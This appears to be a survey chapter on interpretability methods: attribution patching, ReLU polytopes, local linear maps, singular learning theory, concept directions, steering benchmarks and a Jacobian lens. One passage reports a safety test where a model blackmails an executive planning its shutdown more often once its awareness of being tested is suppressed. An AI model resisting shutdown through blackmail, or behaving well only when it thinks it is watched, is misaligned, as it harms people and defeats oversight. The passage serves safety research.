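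| Input | Active neurons | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | First | x | +1 |
| x > 1 | Both | 2 − x | −1 |

At x = 0.9, the output is 0.9 and the slope is +1. If x rises by 1, the slope predicts an output of 1.9, but the true output at x = 1.9 is 1.9 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.1. The predicted change is +1 and the true change is −0.8, so the prediction has the wrong sign. The second neuron causes the whole error, but a local explanation would leave it out because the neuron is inactive at x = 0.9 and its derivative there is zero.

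Real models usually have smoother functions, whose second derivatives give some warning of a bend. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

Δ − ∇M · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. They can compute the first term for about three times the cost of a backward pass. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and an estimate with a score near 1 may be wrong even in sign.

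Zhang and Wang find that most of the error comes from the layers after the changed neuron, rather than from the curvature of the neuron's own function. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the neuron alone had errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction. Splitting δ into five steps and correcting at each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

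This method assumes that the function is smooth along the whole path. For the two-neuron function at x = 0.9, the second derivative is zero, so the reliability score is 0, the best possible, and the correction changes nothing. Using five steps helps, because the slopes at 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 are +1, −1, −1, −1 and −1. Multiplying each slope by the step of 0.2 and adding the results gives −0.6, close to the true value of −0.8. A smooth function with a sharp enough bend would cause nearly the same problem.

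A few components may account for most of the error. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* traces 80% of it to four components. The errors were also consistent across the calibration and test prompts, so a few direct measurements can correct many estimates.

### How ReLU networks divide their input

The two-neuron function is exactly linear within each row of the table. Any network made of matrices, constants and ReLUs is also linear for a fixed pattern of active neurons. Once we know which neurons are active, we can delete the inactive ones and multiply out the remaining matrices to get a single linear map plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs with the same pattern form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. These polytopes are called the network's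 linear regions, and they may extend to infinity.

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, but many cannot occur. The two-neuron function has three regions instead of four, because x can't be below 0 and above 1 at once. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) gives a tighter upper limit, with one factor for each layer l:

regions ≤ Πₗ [C(nₗ, 0) + C(nₗ, 1) + … + C(nₗ, dₗ)]

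Here nₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n, and dₗ is the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths so far. For our function, this gives 1 + 2 = 3. A network with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons can have at most 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions, far fewer than the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns.

However, the limit on the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. For one ReLU layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the dimensions of an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, the limit is a number with about 750 digits. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that existing algorithms can list every region for networks with thousands of neurons, but that most modern networks have at least ten times as many neurons.

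### Polytopes as units of explanation

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed using these regions to explain what networks have learned. Researchers had mostly used neurons or directions in activation space. Many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

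Black and colleagues object to describing activations by direction alone, because nonlinear functions make scale important. If direction alone determined an activation's meaning, scaling the activation up would only strengthen that meaning. But when they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, InceptionV1 classified it as a cheetah. The two-neuron function shows how this can happen, since its output is 0.5 at x = 0.5 but −1 at x = 3.

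The case for polytopes is that they describe a ReLU network exactly, without the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Black and colleagues give each polytope a code with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Neighbouring polytopes differ only in whether one neuron is active, so their linear maps should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. (Our function's slope reverses at x = 1 because the second neuron has a weight of −2.) A concept would then be a group of nearby polytopes with similar maps, which is close to a concept region in activation space.

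They tested three predictions. The first was that polytopes with similar codes would share a meaning. When they grouped tokens by their codes in GPT-2 Small, they found clusters for "http" and "https" in an early layer and for groups of patients in medical trials in a later one. But grouping the raw activations and using a standard method for finding directions also gave meaningful clusters. The results support the claim that codes carry meaning, but they don't show that codes carry more meaning than directions do.

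The second prediction was that polytope boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This held after allowing for the distance between the activations. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

The third prediction, that a scaled activation would change class where boundaries were dense, was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero. But when Black and colleagues scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. A large activation can move a long way while crossing few boundaries, so counting them doesn't show how far it can move before its meaning changes.

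The number of regions is a serious problem for the proposal. In a large network, almost every input probably has its own pattern of active neurons, so a list of polytopes and their maps would be little better than a lookup table. Clustering the codes shortens the list but puts each activation in only one cluster, even though a sentence can involve many concepts at once. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to break a polytope description into features we can understand separately, and they are unsure whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

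Current language models raise two further problems for polytopes. Their MLPs mostly use smooth activation functions, so the slope changes gradually and the regions have no sharp edges. Attention also multiplies activations from different positions together, which a fixed linear map can't do. Polytopes therefore lose their main advantage, exactness, on the models most people want to explain.

### An exact linear map for one text

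One can still find a linear map that reproduces a transformer's output for a single text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extends the method of Elhage and colleagues, who held attention shares fixed in models without MLPs. Golden writes every operation as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. In attention, A(x) contains the shares. In normalisation, it divides by the size of the vector, and in an MLP it includes the nonlinear factor. If we freeze these matrices at their values for one text, all the remaining operations are linear and combine into one matrix per token:

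y = J⁺₁x₁ + J⁺₂x₂ + J⁺₃x₃ + …

where xᵢ is the starting vector of token i and y is the final vector that the model converts into scores. Golden calls the set of matrices J⁺ the "detached Jacobian", because the program detaches the frozen factors before it computes derivatives. The error was about one part in a million in float32, and the models included a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In a revised paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the error is below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers, for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

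Despite its name, the detached Jacobian doesn't predict how the output responds to small changes in the input. For example, RMSNorm divides the input (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). The detached Jacobian treats this divisor as fixed, so multiplying it by the input reproduces the output. But if we double the input to (6, 8), the true output stays the same, while the fixed divisor gives double the output. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change in this direction, but multiplying it by the input gives (0, 0) instead of the output.

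Golden calls the map "pointwise" linear because it is accurate only at the input where one computes it and becomes very different a short distance away. He considers this less important for language models because real inputs are always tokens, with nothing in between. That is fair, but people often want to know what would happen if one word of a prompt were different. Changing a word can alter the matrices for all the other words too, so the old map doesn't show what would happen.

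Exactness at one point is also a weak test. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) maps x to y, and we can write it down without looking inside the model. The detached Jacobian is more informative because its factors come from the model's own operations, so we should judge it by whether we can learn anything from its contents.

Golden found that a few singular vectors dominate each matrix, and that many of them correspond to relevant words. After "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main output directions correspond to "most" and "first", and the input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square) averaged about 1.06 for the first token in this model and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so one direction accounts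 for nearly all of the sum for that token.

Golden also computed a map from "The Golden Gate", applied it to other prompts and mixed the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". He takes this as evidence that the map captures real meaning. However, a map with one dominant direction sends almost any input towards the same output, so the experiment mainly confirms which output the map produces. It doesn't show that the map predicts the model's normal response to a new prompt.

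Other work suggests that some parts of a language model are close to linear over a wider range of inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) finds that the ordinary Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B's layers have similar singular values for different inputs. It uses linear approximations of the layers to plan changes to activations. Similar singular values alone would be weak evidence of linearity, since even very different rotations all have singular values of 1, so the paper also considers whether the leading directions agree.

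*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that a Jacobian averaged over several examples modelled some relations between word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7b nearly as well as a version with an added constant. An averaged Jacobian that works for many words is more useful than an exact map for one text, but the study did not test whether the models' own computation depends on these linear relations.

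### The shape of the loss around a trained model

We can also hold the data fixed and vary the weights. Let L(w) be the model's average loss when its weights are w. The loss landscape is L pictured as a height above the space of all possible weights, and training moves the weights downhill. A trained model sits near a low point w*, and the shape of the landscape around w* shows which changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

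Some changes to the weights leave the model's function unchanged, such as doubling a query matrix and halving the key matrix. A network with two weights is a simple example. It multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero, so its loss is proportional to (ab)². The loss is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the best weights form a cross. By contrast, the loss a² + b² is zero only when both weights are zero.

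For a² + b², the weights with loss below ε form a disc of area πε. For (ab)², with both weights between −1 and 1, the area is

4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

| Loss below | Area for a² + b² | Area for (ab)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, the disc's area also shrinks by a factor of 100. The cross's area shrinks by a factor of only about 6 the first time and 7 the second, whereas without the logarithm it would shrink by a factor of 10 each time. At a loss below 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008% of the square and the cross covers 5.6%. It takes about 13.6 bits to specify a region the size of the disc and 4.2 bits for one the size of the cross, so the weights of the second model can be much less precise.

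Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models of this kind, turns the comparison into a general measure. For small ε, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The disc has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has λ = d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that λ is lower than this whenever the best weights form a curve or surface. Counting weights therefore overstates such a model's complexity.

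The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one trained model. Its advantage over raw weights and distances is that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave it the same (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). For example, changing a² + b² to 4a² + b² halves the area but keeps the exponent at 1. The coefficient can also differ where the second derivatives are the same. All the second derivatives of (ab)² are zero at the centre of the cross, as they are for a constant function.

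In Bayesian statistics, λ sets a penalty for complexity of about λ ln n, where n is the number of data points. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower λ is therefore more probable. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to describe which algorithm a model will settle on. But language models learn by a form of gradient descent, and *Math for AI safety* lists as an open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions this kind of training finds.

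### Finding structure by disturbing the weights

Nobody can calculate these volumes exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. A program changes the trained weights by random amounts, favouring weights with low loss and pulling them back towards w*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ (average L(w) − L(w*))

where n is the number of data points and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If many directions are nearly flat, the loss rises little on average and the estimate is low. The result depends on β and on the strength of the pull. The pull also uses ordinary distances between weights, so the estimate can depend on the choice of coordinates even though the true coefficient doesn't.

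Such estimates are hard to check without a known answer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables, such as (ab)². Researchers can test their samplers against these exact values, though a sampler that works with two weights could still fail with billions.

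*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the coefficient during training alongside changes in the models' structure and behaviour. It calls the results "preliminary evidence" of a fundamental link. A single number for the whole model can show that something has changed but not where, so later work varies only some of the weights. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have used refined coefficients of this kind to follow how attention heads specialise during training.

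To connect weights to particular kinds of text, *Structural Inference* (2025) measures susceptibilities in small language models. For a token whose prediction has loss ℓ, the susceptibility is

χ = −covariance of (L(w) − L(w*)) and (ℓ(w) − L(w))

over the sampled weights. It is negative if changes that harm the model in general harm this prediction more than average. Suppose that half of all tokens are verbs, with loss a², and half are nouns, with loss b². The average loss is (a² + b²)/2. If b stays at zero and only a varies, the loss on verbs rises above the average by a²/2 and the loss on nouns falls below it by the same amount. Verbs then have a negative susceptibility and nouns a positive one, which correctly links the weight a to verbs.

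*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) studies clusters of susceptibilities in language models, and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends singular learning theory to much larger models. These measurements don't require a dictionary of directions or assume that the model is linear. But a susceptibility shows which predictions depend on a set of weights, but not how, so two attention heads that help with verbs in different ways could have similar susceptibilities.

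## Directions and regions in activation space

Much of the research on the internals of language models treats each activation vector as a point in activation space, or latent space, and looks for directions and regions that correspond to concepts. This research is about what the points represent, whereas a derivative describes only how a model's output changes near one point.

### The case for geometry

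In *LLMs and Beyond*, Drexler argues that a language model processes meanings, which it encodes as geometry. Concepts become directions, categories become clusters, and reasoning is a series of vector transformations. He objects to the usual description of these models as programs that predict tokens from statistical patterns, because predicting tokens is the training objective and the model handles only vectors between its first and last layers.

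He also points out that one geometry can cover different kinds of data. Some systems place pictures and text in the same space. In one language model, the direction for unsafe code is also active on pictures of people bypassing security measures. A description in terms of tokens or pixels would have no common term for the code and the pictures.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use a contrast from neuroscience that they take from Barack and Krakauer. On the "Sherringtonian" view, thinking results from connections between individual neurons in circuits, while on the "Hopfieldian" view it results from representational spaces, which populations of neurons implement through their joint activity. Zou and colleagues accept that circuits have explained simple mechanisms, but they think representational spaces are more promising for complex ones. They therefore propose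 to study representations and set the lower-level mechanisms aside. They place representational spaces at Marr's algorithmic level.

Zou and colleagues' approach has two steps, which the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) calls reading and control. Reading finds the direction for a concept by comparing activations on contrasting inputs. Control, also known as steering, changes activations along that direction to alter what the model does. With these methods, they raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points.

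They also claim that circuits are unlikely to explain neural networks fully, even in principle. Their evidence is that some networks keep working after entire layers are removed. This argument is weak because a network with several redundant circuits for the same job would also keep working without one of its layers. Their practical argument is better. Finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work, while finding a direction can take little more than a hundred examples.

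### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept by a fixed direction that has the same meaning whatever else the activation represents. In the standard example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so either difference can serve as a direction for gender.

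Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn this idea into a measurement. Suppose a network receives pictures of squares (s = 1) and circles (s = −1), each of them red (c = 1) or blue (c = −1). Apart from a constant, the average activation for each of the four classes is

μ = sS + cC + scX

S and C are vectors for shape and colour, and X contains whatever depends on the combination of the two. Yang and colleagues assume that the three are perpendicular. Turning a red circle into a red square changes the average by 2S + 2X, while turning a blue circle into a blue square changes it by 2S − 2X. The cosine of the angle between these changes is

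P = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |X|² / |S|²

P measures how parallel the two versions of the shape direction are. If X is zero, P is 1 and the hypothesis holds exactly for shape. If X is half as long as S, P is 0.6, so the hypothesis can be partly true of a concept.

A low P makes a direction less reliable on new kinds of input. If we find the shape direction from red objects and use it to classify blue ones, the error rate is roughly Φ(−DP), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. D is half the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the spread of the blue examples along the direction. With D = 2, the error rate is 2.3% when P is 1, 11.5% when P is 0.6, and 50% when P is zero.

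For a linear network with two layers, Yang and colleagues also derive the value that P approaches at the end of training:

P = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

where ν_in and ν_out are the same ratio computed from the raw inputs and from the target outputs. If either is zero, P reaches 1. This happens when training uses separate labels for shape and colour. Next-token prediction has noisier targets, so it offers no such guarantee.

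Nonlinear functions weaken the effect further. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, passing activations through a ReLU or an S-shaped function cannot raise a positive P and generally lowers it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model from Google, using 18 translation directions such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs for each. When they removed the nonlinear function from the MLP just before the activations, P rose for all 18. Classifiers built from the altered activations worked as well or better on new examples for 17 of them, though the average gain was only about one percentage point. The model does not normally compute these altered activations, so the method may find better directions without showing that later layers use them.

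### How many directions fit

A residual stream with 4,096 entries could represent only 4,096 concepts if their directions had to be perpendicular. Superposition allows more because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. Drexler puts the number above 10²⁰ for directions whose pairwise cosines are at most 0.15.

One can derive this figure by choosing directions at random. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. Much larger values are very rare:

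probability that the cosine exceeds c < exp(−dc²/2)

For c = 0.15, the exponent is −4,096 × 0.0225 / 2, or about −46, so the probability is below e⁻⁴⁶, about 10⁻²⁰. Suppose we add random directions one at a time and discard any new one whose cosine with an earlier one exceeds 0.15. Once we have N directions, the chance of discarding the next is at most N × 10⁻²⁰, so we keep most new directions until N approaches 10²⁰.

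Drexler's footnote mistakenly equates a cosine below 0.05 with an angle of less than 3°. Such vectors are within 3° of being perpendicular, whereas two vectors 3° apart have a cosine of 0.9986. He also suggests that a cosine above 0.05 probably reflects something the model learned, since random cosines are usually much smaller. That is reasonable for a single pair chosen in advance, but in a dictionary of a million random directions, each direction would have a cosine beyond ±0.05 with about 1,400 others by chance.

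The model can use far fewer directions at once than the space can hold. Suppose an activation is the sum of 50 random directions, each with length one. Taking the dot product with one of them gives about 1. Taking it with an inactive direction gives the sum of 50 accidental cosines, which partly cancel, so its typical size is

√(50/4,096) = 0.11

If a direction counts as active whenever the dot product exceeds 0.5, about three in a million inactive directions will exceed this threshold by chance. That gives about three false positives per activation with a million concepts, and about 300 trillion with 10²⁰. If 1,000 directions are active instead of 50, the typical interference rises to 0.49, and about one in six inactive directions exceeds the threshold.

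A trained model can improve on random directions, for example by giving concepts that often occur together directions that are closer to perpendicular. Even so, 10²⁰ is a poor estimate of how many concepts a model can work with. Drexler describes an activation as dozens of components from a vocabulary of millions, which fits this arithmetic much better.

### Ways to find a direction

The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it:

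w = average h with the concept − average h without it

To detect the concept in a new activation h, one computes h · w. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of w to h during the run. A linear probe also gives a direction, but its w is fitted to make 1 / (1 + exp(−h · w)) as close as possible to 1 on texts with the concept and to 0 on the rest.

The best direction for detecting a feature can be a poor one for steering, because adding it to an activation can change other features too. Suppose an activation has two entries, (s + n, n), where s is 1 for polite text and −1 for rude text, and n is how formal the text is. If polite and rude texts are equally formal on average, the difference in means is (2, 0). A probe would do better with (1, −1), because the dot product is then exactly s and formality cancels out. For steering, adding (2, 0) to a rude text's activation, (−1 + n, n), gives (1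 + n, n), which represents a polite text that is just as formal. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (n, n − 1), which represents a polite text with its formality reduced by 1.

Zou and colleagues use linear artificial tomography. They show the model a text, ask how much of some concept it contains, and record the activations just before the model answers. They then subtract pairs of activations and take the direction in which the differences vary most. The method requires no labels, but it relies on the question to make the concept the main source of variation.

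A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once, without a list of concepts. It computes a set of latents f from each activation and uses them to rebuild it:

f = σ(Ah + b), h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where σ is a nonlinear function that sets most latents to zero, A and b are learned numbers, and each d is a learned direction. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate each latent and gives it a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

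A readable label for an autoencoder latent is weak evidence that the model learned that concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random weights, and an automated method rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, which an autoencoder can find.

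### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoders. For each concept, a language model wrote training examples and harder test passages, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense. The supervised methods were trained on 144 examples per concept.

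The detection score in the table is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering | Steering wins against the autoencoder |
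|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
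| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested | not tested |

On average, prompting the model to include the concept steered it better than any change to its activations. LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that edits activations, came closest. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was the best of the methods that use a single direction. It trains its direction both to detect the concept and to make suitable text more likely. It nearly matched prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one.

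The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. The example of politeness and formality suggests one reason, though Wu and colleagues did not test it. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's latent similarly improved detection, from 0.695 to 0.917, but made steering slightly worse. Much of the autoencoder's weakness at detection therefore came from labels that pointed to the wrong latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling tends to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

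A word-count classifier that does not use the model's activations scored 0.914, which is only 0.028 below the best method. When a probe detects one of these concepts in the activations, we therefore learn little more than that the text contains certain words. Steering is better evidence because it tests whether the direction changes the model's output.

The benchmark is less fair to linear artificial tomography. Wu and colleagues took activations from ordinary instructions and responses, without the question that Zou and colleagues use to bring out the concept, so the table does not show how well the full method works.

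### Geometry during inference

A classifier can also detect information that the model fails to use. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave models a game in which each trial presents one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq". The player answers "left" or "right" and wins $25, $5 or nothing. Occasionally, without warning, the correct answers for all four words reverse. A player who has worked out that the game has two sets of rules can switch every answer after one mistake, while one who has memorised each word's answer separately must relearn all four.

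Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the trial right after the first mistake. The open-weight models they started from met this standard in 16.2% of sessions, far less often than people. Larger models met it more often than smaller ones.

The models' activations contained information about the current rules in both kinds of session. Just before a new word appeared, a linear classifier could identify the rules with about 90% accuracy even in sessions without inference. Zeng and Wang suggest that this is possible because the model's input includes the text of the game so far.

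Successful sessions differed in having a more regular geometry. When Zeng and Wang trained a classifier to identify the rules from trials with two of the words and tested it on trials with the other two, accuracy was 75.4% in sessions without inference and 85.0% in sessions with it. The parallelism of the rule direction across words, measured in the same way as P, rose from 0.41 to 0.50. The word's identity was almost perfectly readable in both kinds of session.

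These are correlations, so Zeng and Wang also trained models to have the geometry. The training penalised differences between the directions for the same variable in different situations, but did not require the model to predict the game. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. The penalty raised accuracy by 17 to 21 percentage points when applied to the middle or higher layers, but barely helped in the lower layers.

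This is better evidence that geometry matters than any classifier could provide, but it is indirect, because training changes the weights. The penalty also uses labels for which set of rules is in force, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information about the game rather than from the parallel directions. A more direct test would change an existing model's activations during a run.

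### Categories as regions

A single direction suits a property that comes in degrees, such as politeness. A category with separate members, such as countries, may be easier to describe as a region. One option is a cluster, meaning the points close to some average. Another is a polytope with the members as its corners, which contains every weighted average of them. (These polytopes are regions of related meaning, unlike the linear regions of a ReLU network.)

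Changing coordinates by stretching an axis alters distances, so it can move a point from one cluster into another. But a point inside the polytope stays inside, because it is still the same weighted average of the corners after the stretch.

In the seven-day model, the days are the corners of a heptagon. Its centre is an equal mixture of all seven, and every day has a score of zero there. A point can therefore lie inside the region without representing any member of the category.

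Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) includes an experiment on what lies between the vectors for two countries. The researchers followed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the two countries' starting vectors, varying the proportions from entirely one country to entirely the other. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

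In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's position to the other's as the proportions of the blend changed. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward, it stayed near one country's position and then switched abruptly to the other's. These later layers therefore have a separate region for each country, with a fairly sharp boundary between them, and don't simply pass on the proportions of the blend. The linear representation hypothesis describes how two representations differ, but it doesn't predict this boundary.

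### Verbalizable representations

The same paper is mainly about which representations a model can put into words and reason with. The researchers compare these representations to the contents of a "global workspace", an idea from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at an earlier layer. They average it over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J per layer. Applying J to an activation h, and then the model's usual normalisation and its final matrix W_U, gives a score for every token:

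scores = W_U norm(Jh)

Each row of W_U J is a direction for one token. On average, moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, immediately or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, uses W_U without J, as if every layer used the final layer's coordinates.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens detects "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

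Another experiment distinguishes information that is present from information the model uses. The model reads a passage in Spanish and does one of four tasks with it. The lens finds "Spanish" about as often in each task. The researchers then replace "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Normal result | Result after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
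| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

Across eight passages, the exchange changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and had little effect on the others. The model must use some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it doesn't get that information from the direction the lens finds. A probe would have found the same information in all four tasks, so it could not have shown this difference.

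The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks each line in about the right place, so it must represent the line's length. The lens showed no numbers during this task. When the researchers asked the model for the length directly, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

The researchers next measured how much of an ordinary concept direction the model uses. For each unstated middle step, they found a direction by difference in means and split it into two parts: a sum of up to 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping this part alone changed the model's answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions for the concept at their original values. Most of the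 difference-in-means direction was therefore unnecessary for answering the question.

This comparison is partly circular. The researchers define lens directions by their effect on the model's output, so we should expect these directions to change the output more than others do. The contrast between the four tasks is more persuasive, because the definition doesn't imply that exchanging "Spanish" should change the author but not the language of the continuation.

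Removing lens directions had a similarly uneven effect. Removing the ten strongest at each position barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but in the most severe version it reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step to close to zero. The researchers also swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 types of question, and got the answer that matched the replacement in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

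The method is useful in safety testing. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Researchers used the lens to find words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When they removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's recognition of the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the directions were removed.

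### Replications and limits of the lens

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, but warns that some of the evidence may have other explanations or may not hold for other models. Anthropic published invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, including one from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain.

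*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a less favourable test on a much older and smaller model. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and fitting it to 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. This result is a reason not to assume the lens works on every transformer, but it has little bearing on whether the exchanges work in larger ones.

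Other researchers have begun to use lens directions to describe activation space. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) approximates a direction as a sum of a few lens directions and reads off their tokens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models, when compared this way, agree approximately up to a rotation. That would support Drexler's view that different kinds of data lead to similar geometry. We shouldn't expect the coordinates to match exactly, because one can rotate a model's residual stream without changing what the model does.

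A comment under *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from those that find its algorithm, and puts the lens in the first group. Replacing "spider" with "ant" fits this description because it shows that later layers use the animal to compute the number of legs, but not which weights turn "spider" into 8.

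## Curved surfaces in activation space

Politeness fits along a single direction, but the days of the week fit more easily on a circle, where each day can be next to both of its neighbours. Along a single direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. Researchers call such a circle a manifold, meaning a low-dimensional curve or curved surface inside activation space.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports circles of this kind in trained language models. Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the parts of Mistral 7B's activations that concern days and months, and found that the days and the months each formed a ring in calendar order. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) later plotted such activations in three dimensions instead of two,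 and shows that the rings also weave in and out of the plane.

### Why models bend simple quantities

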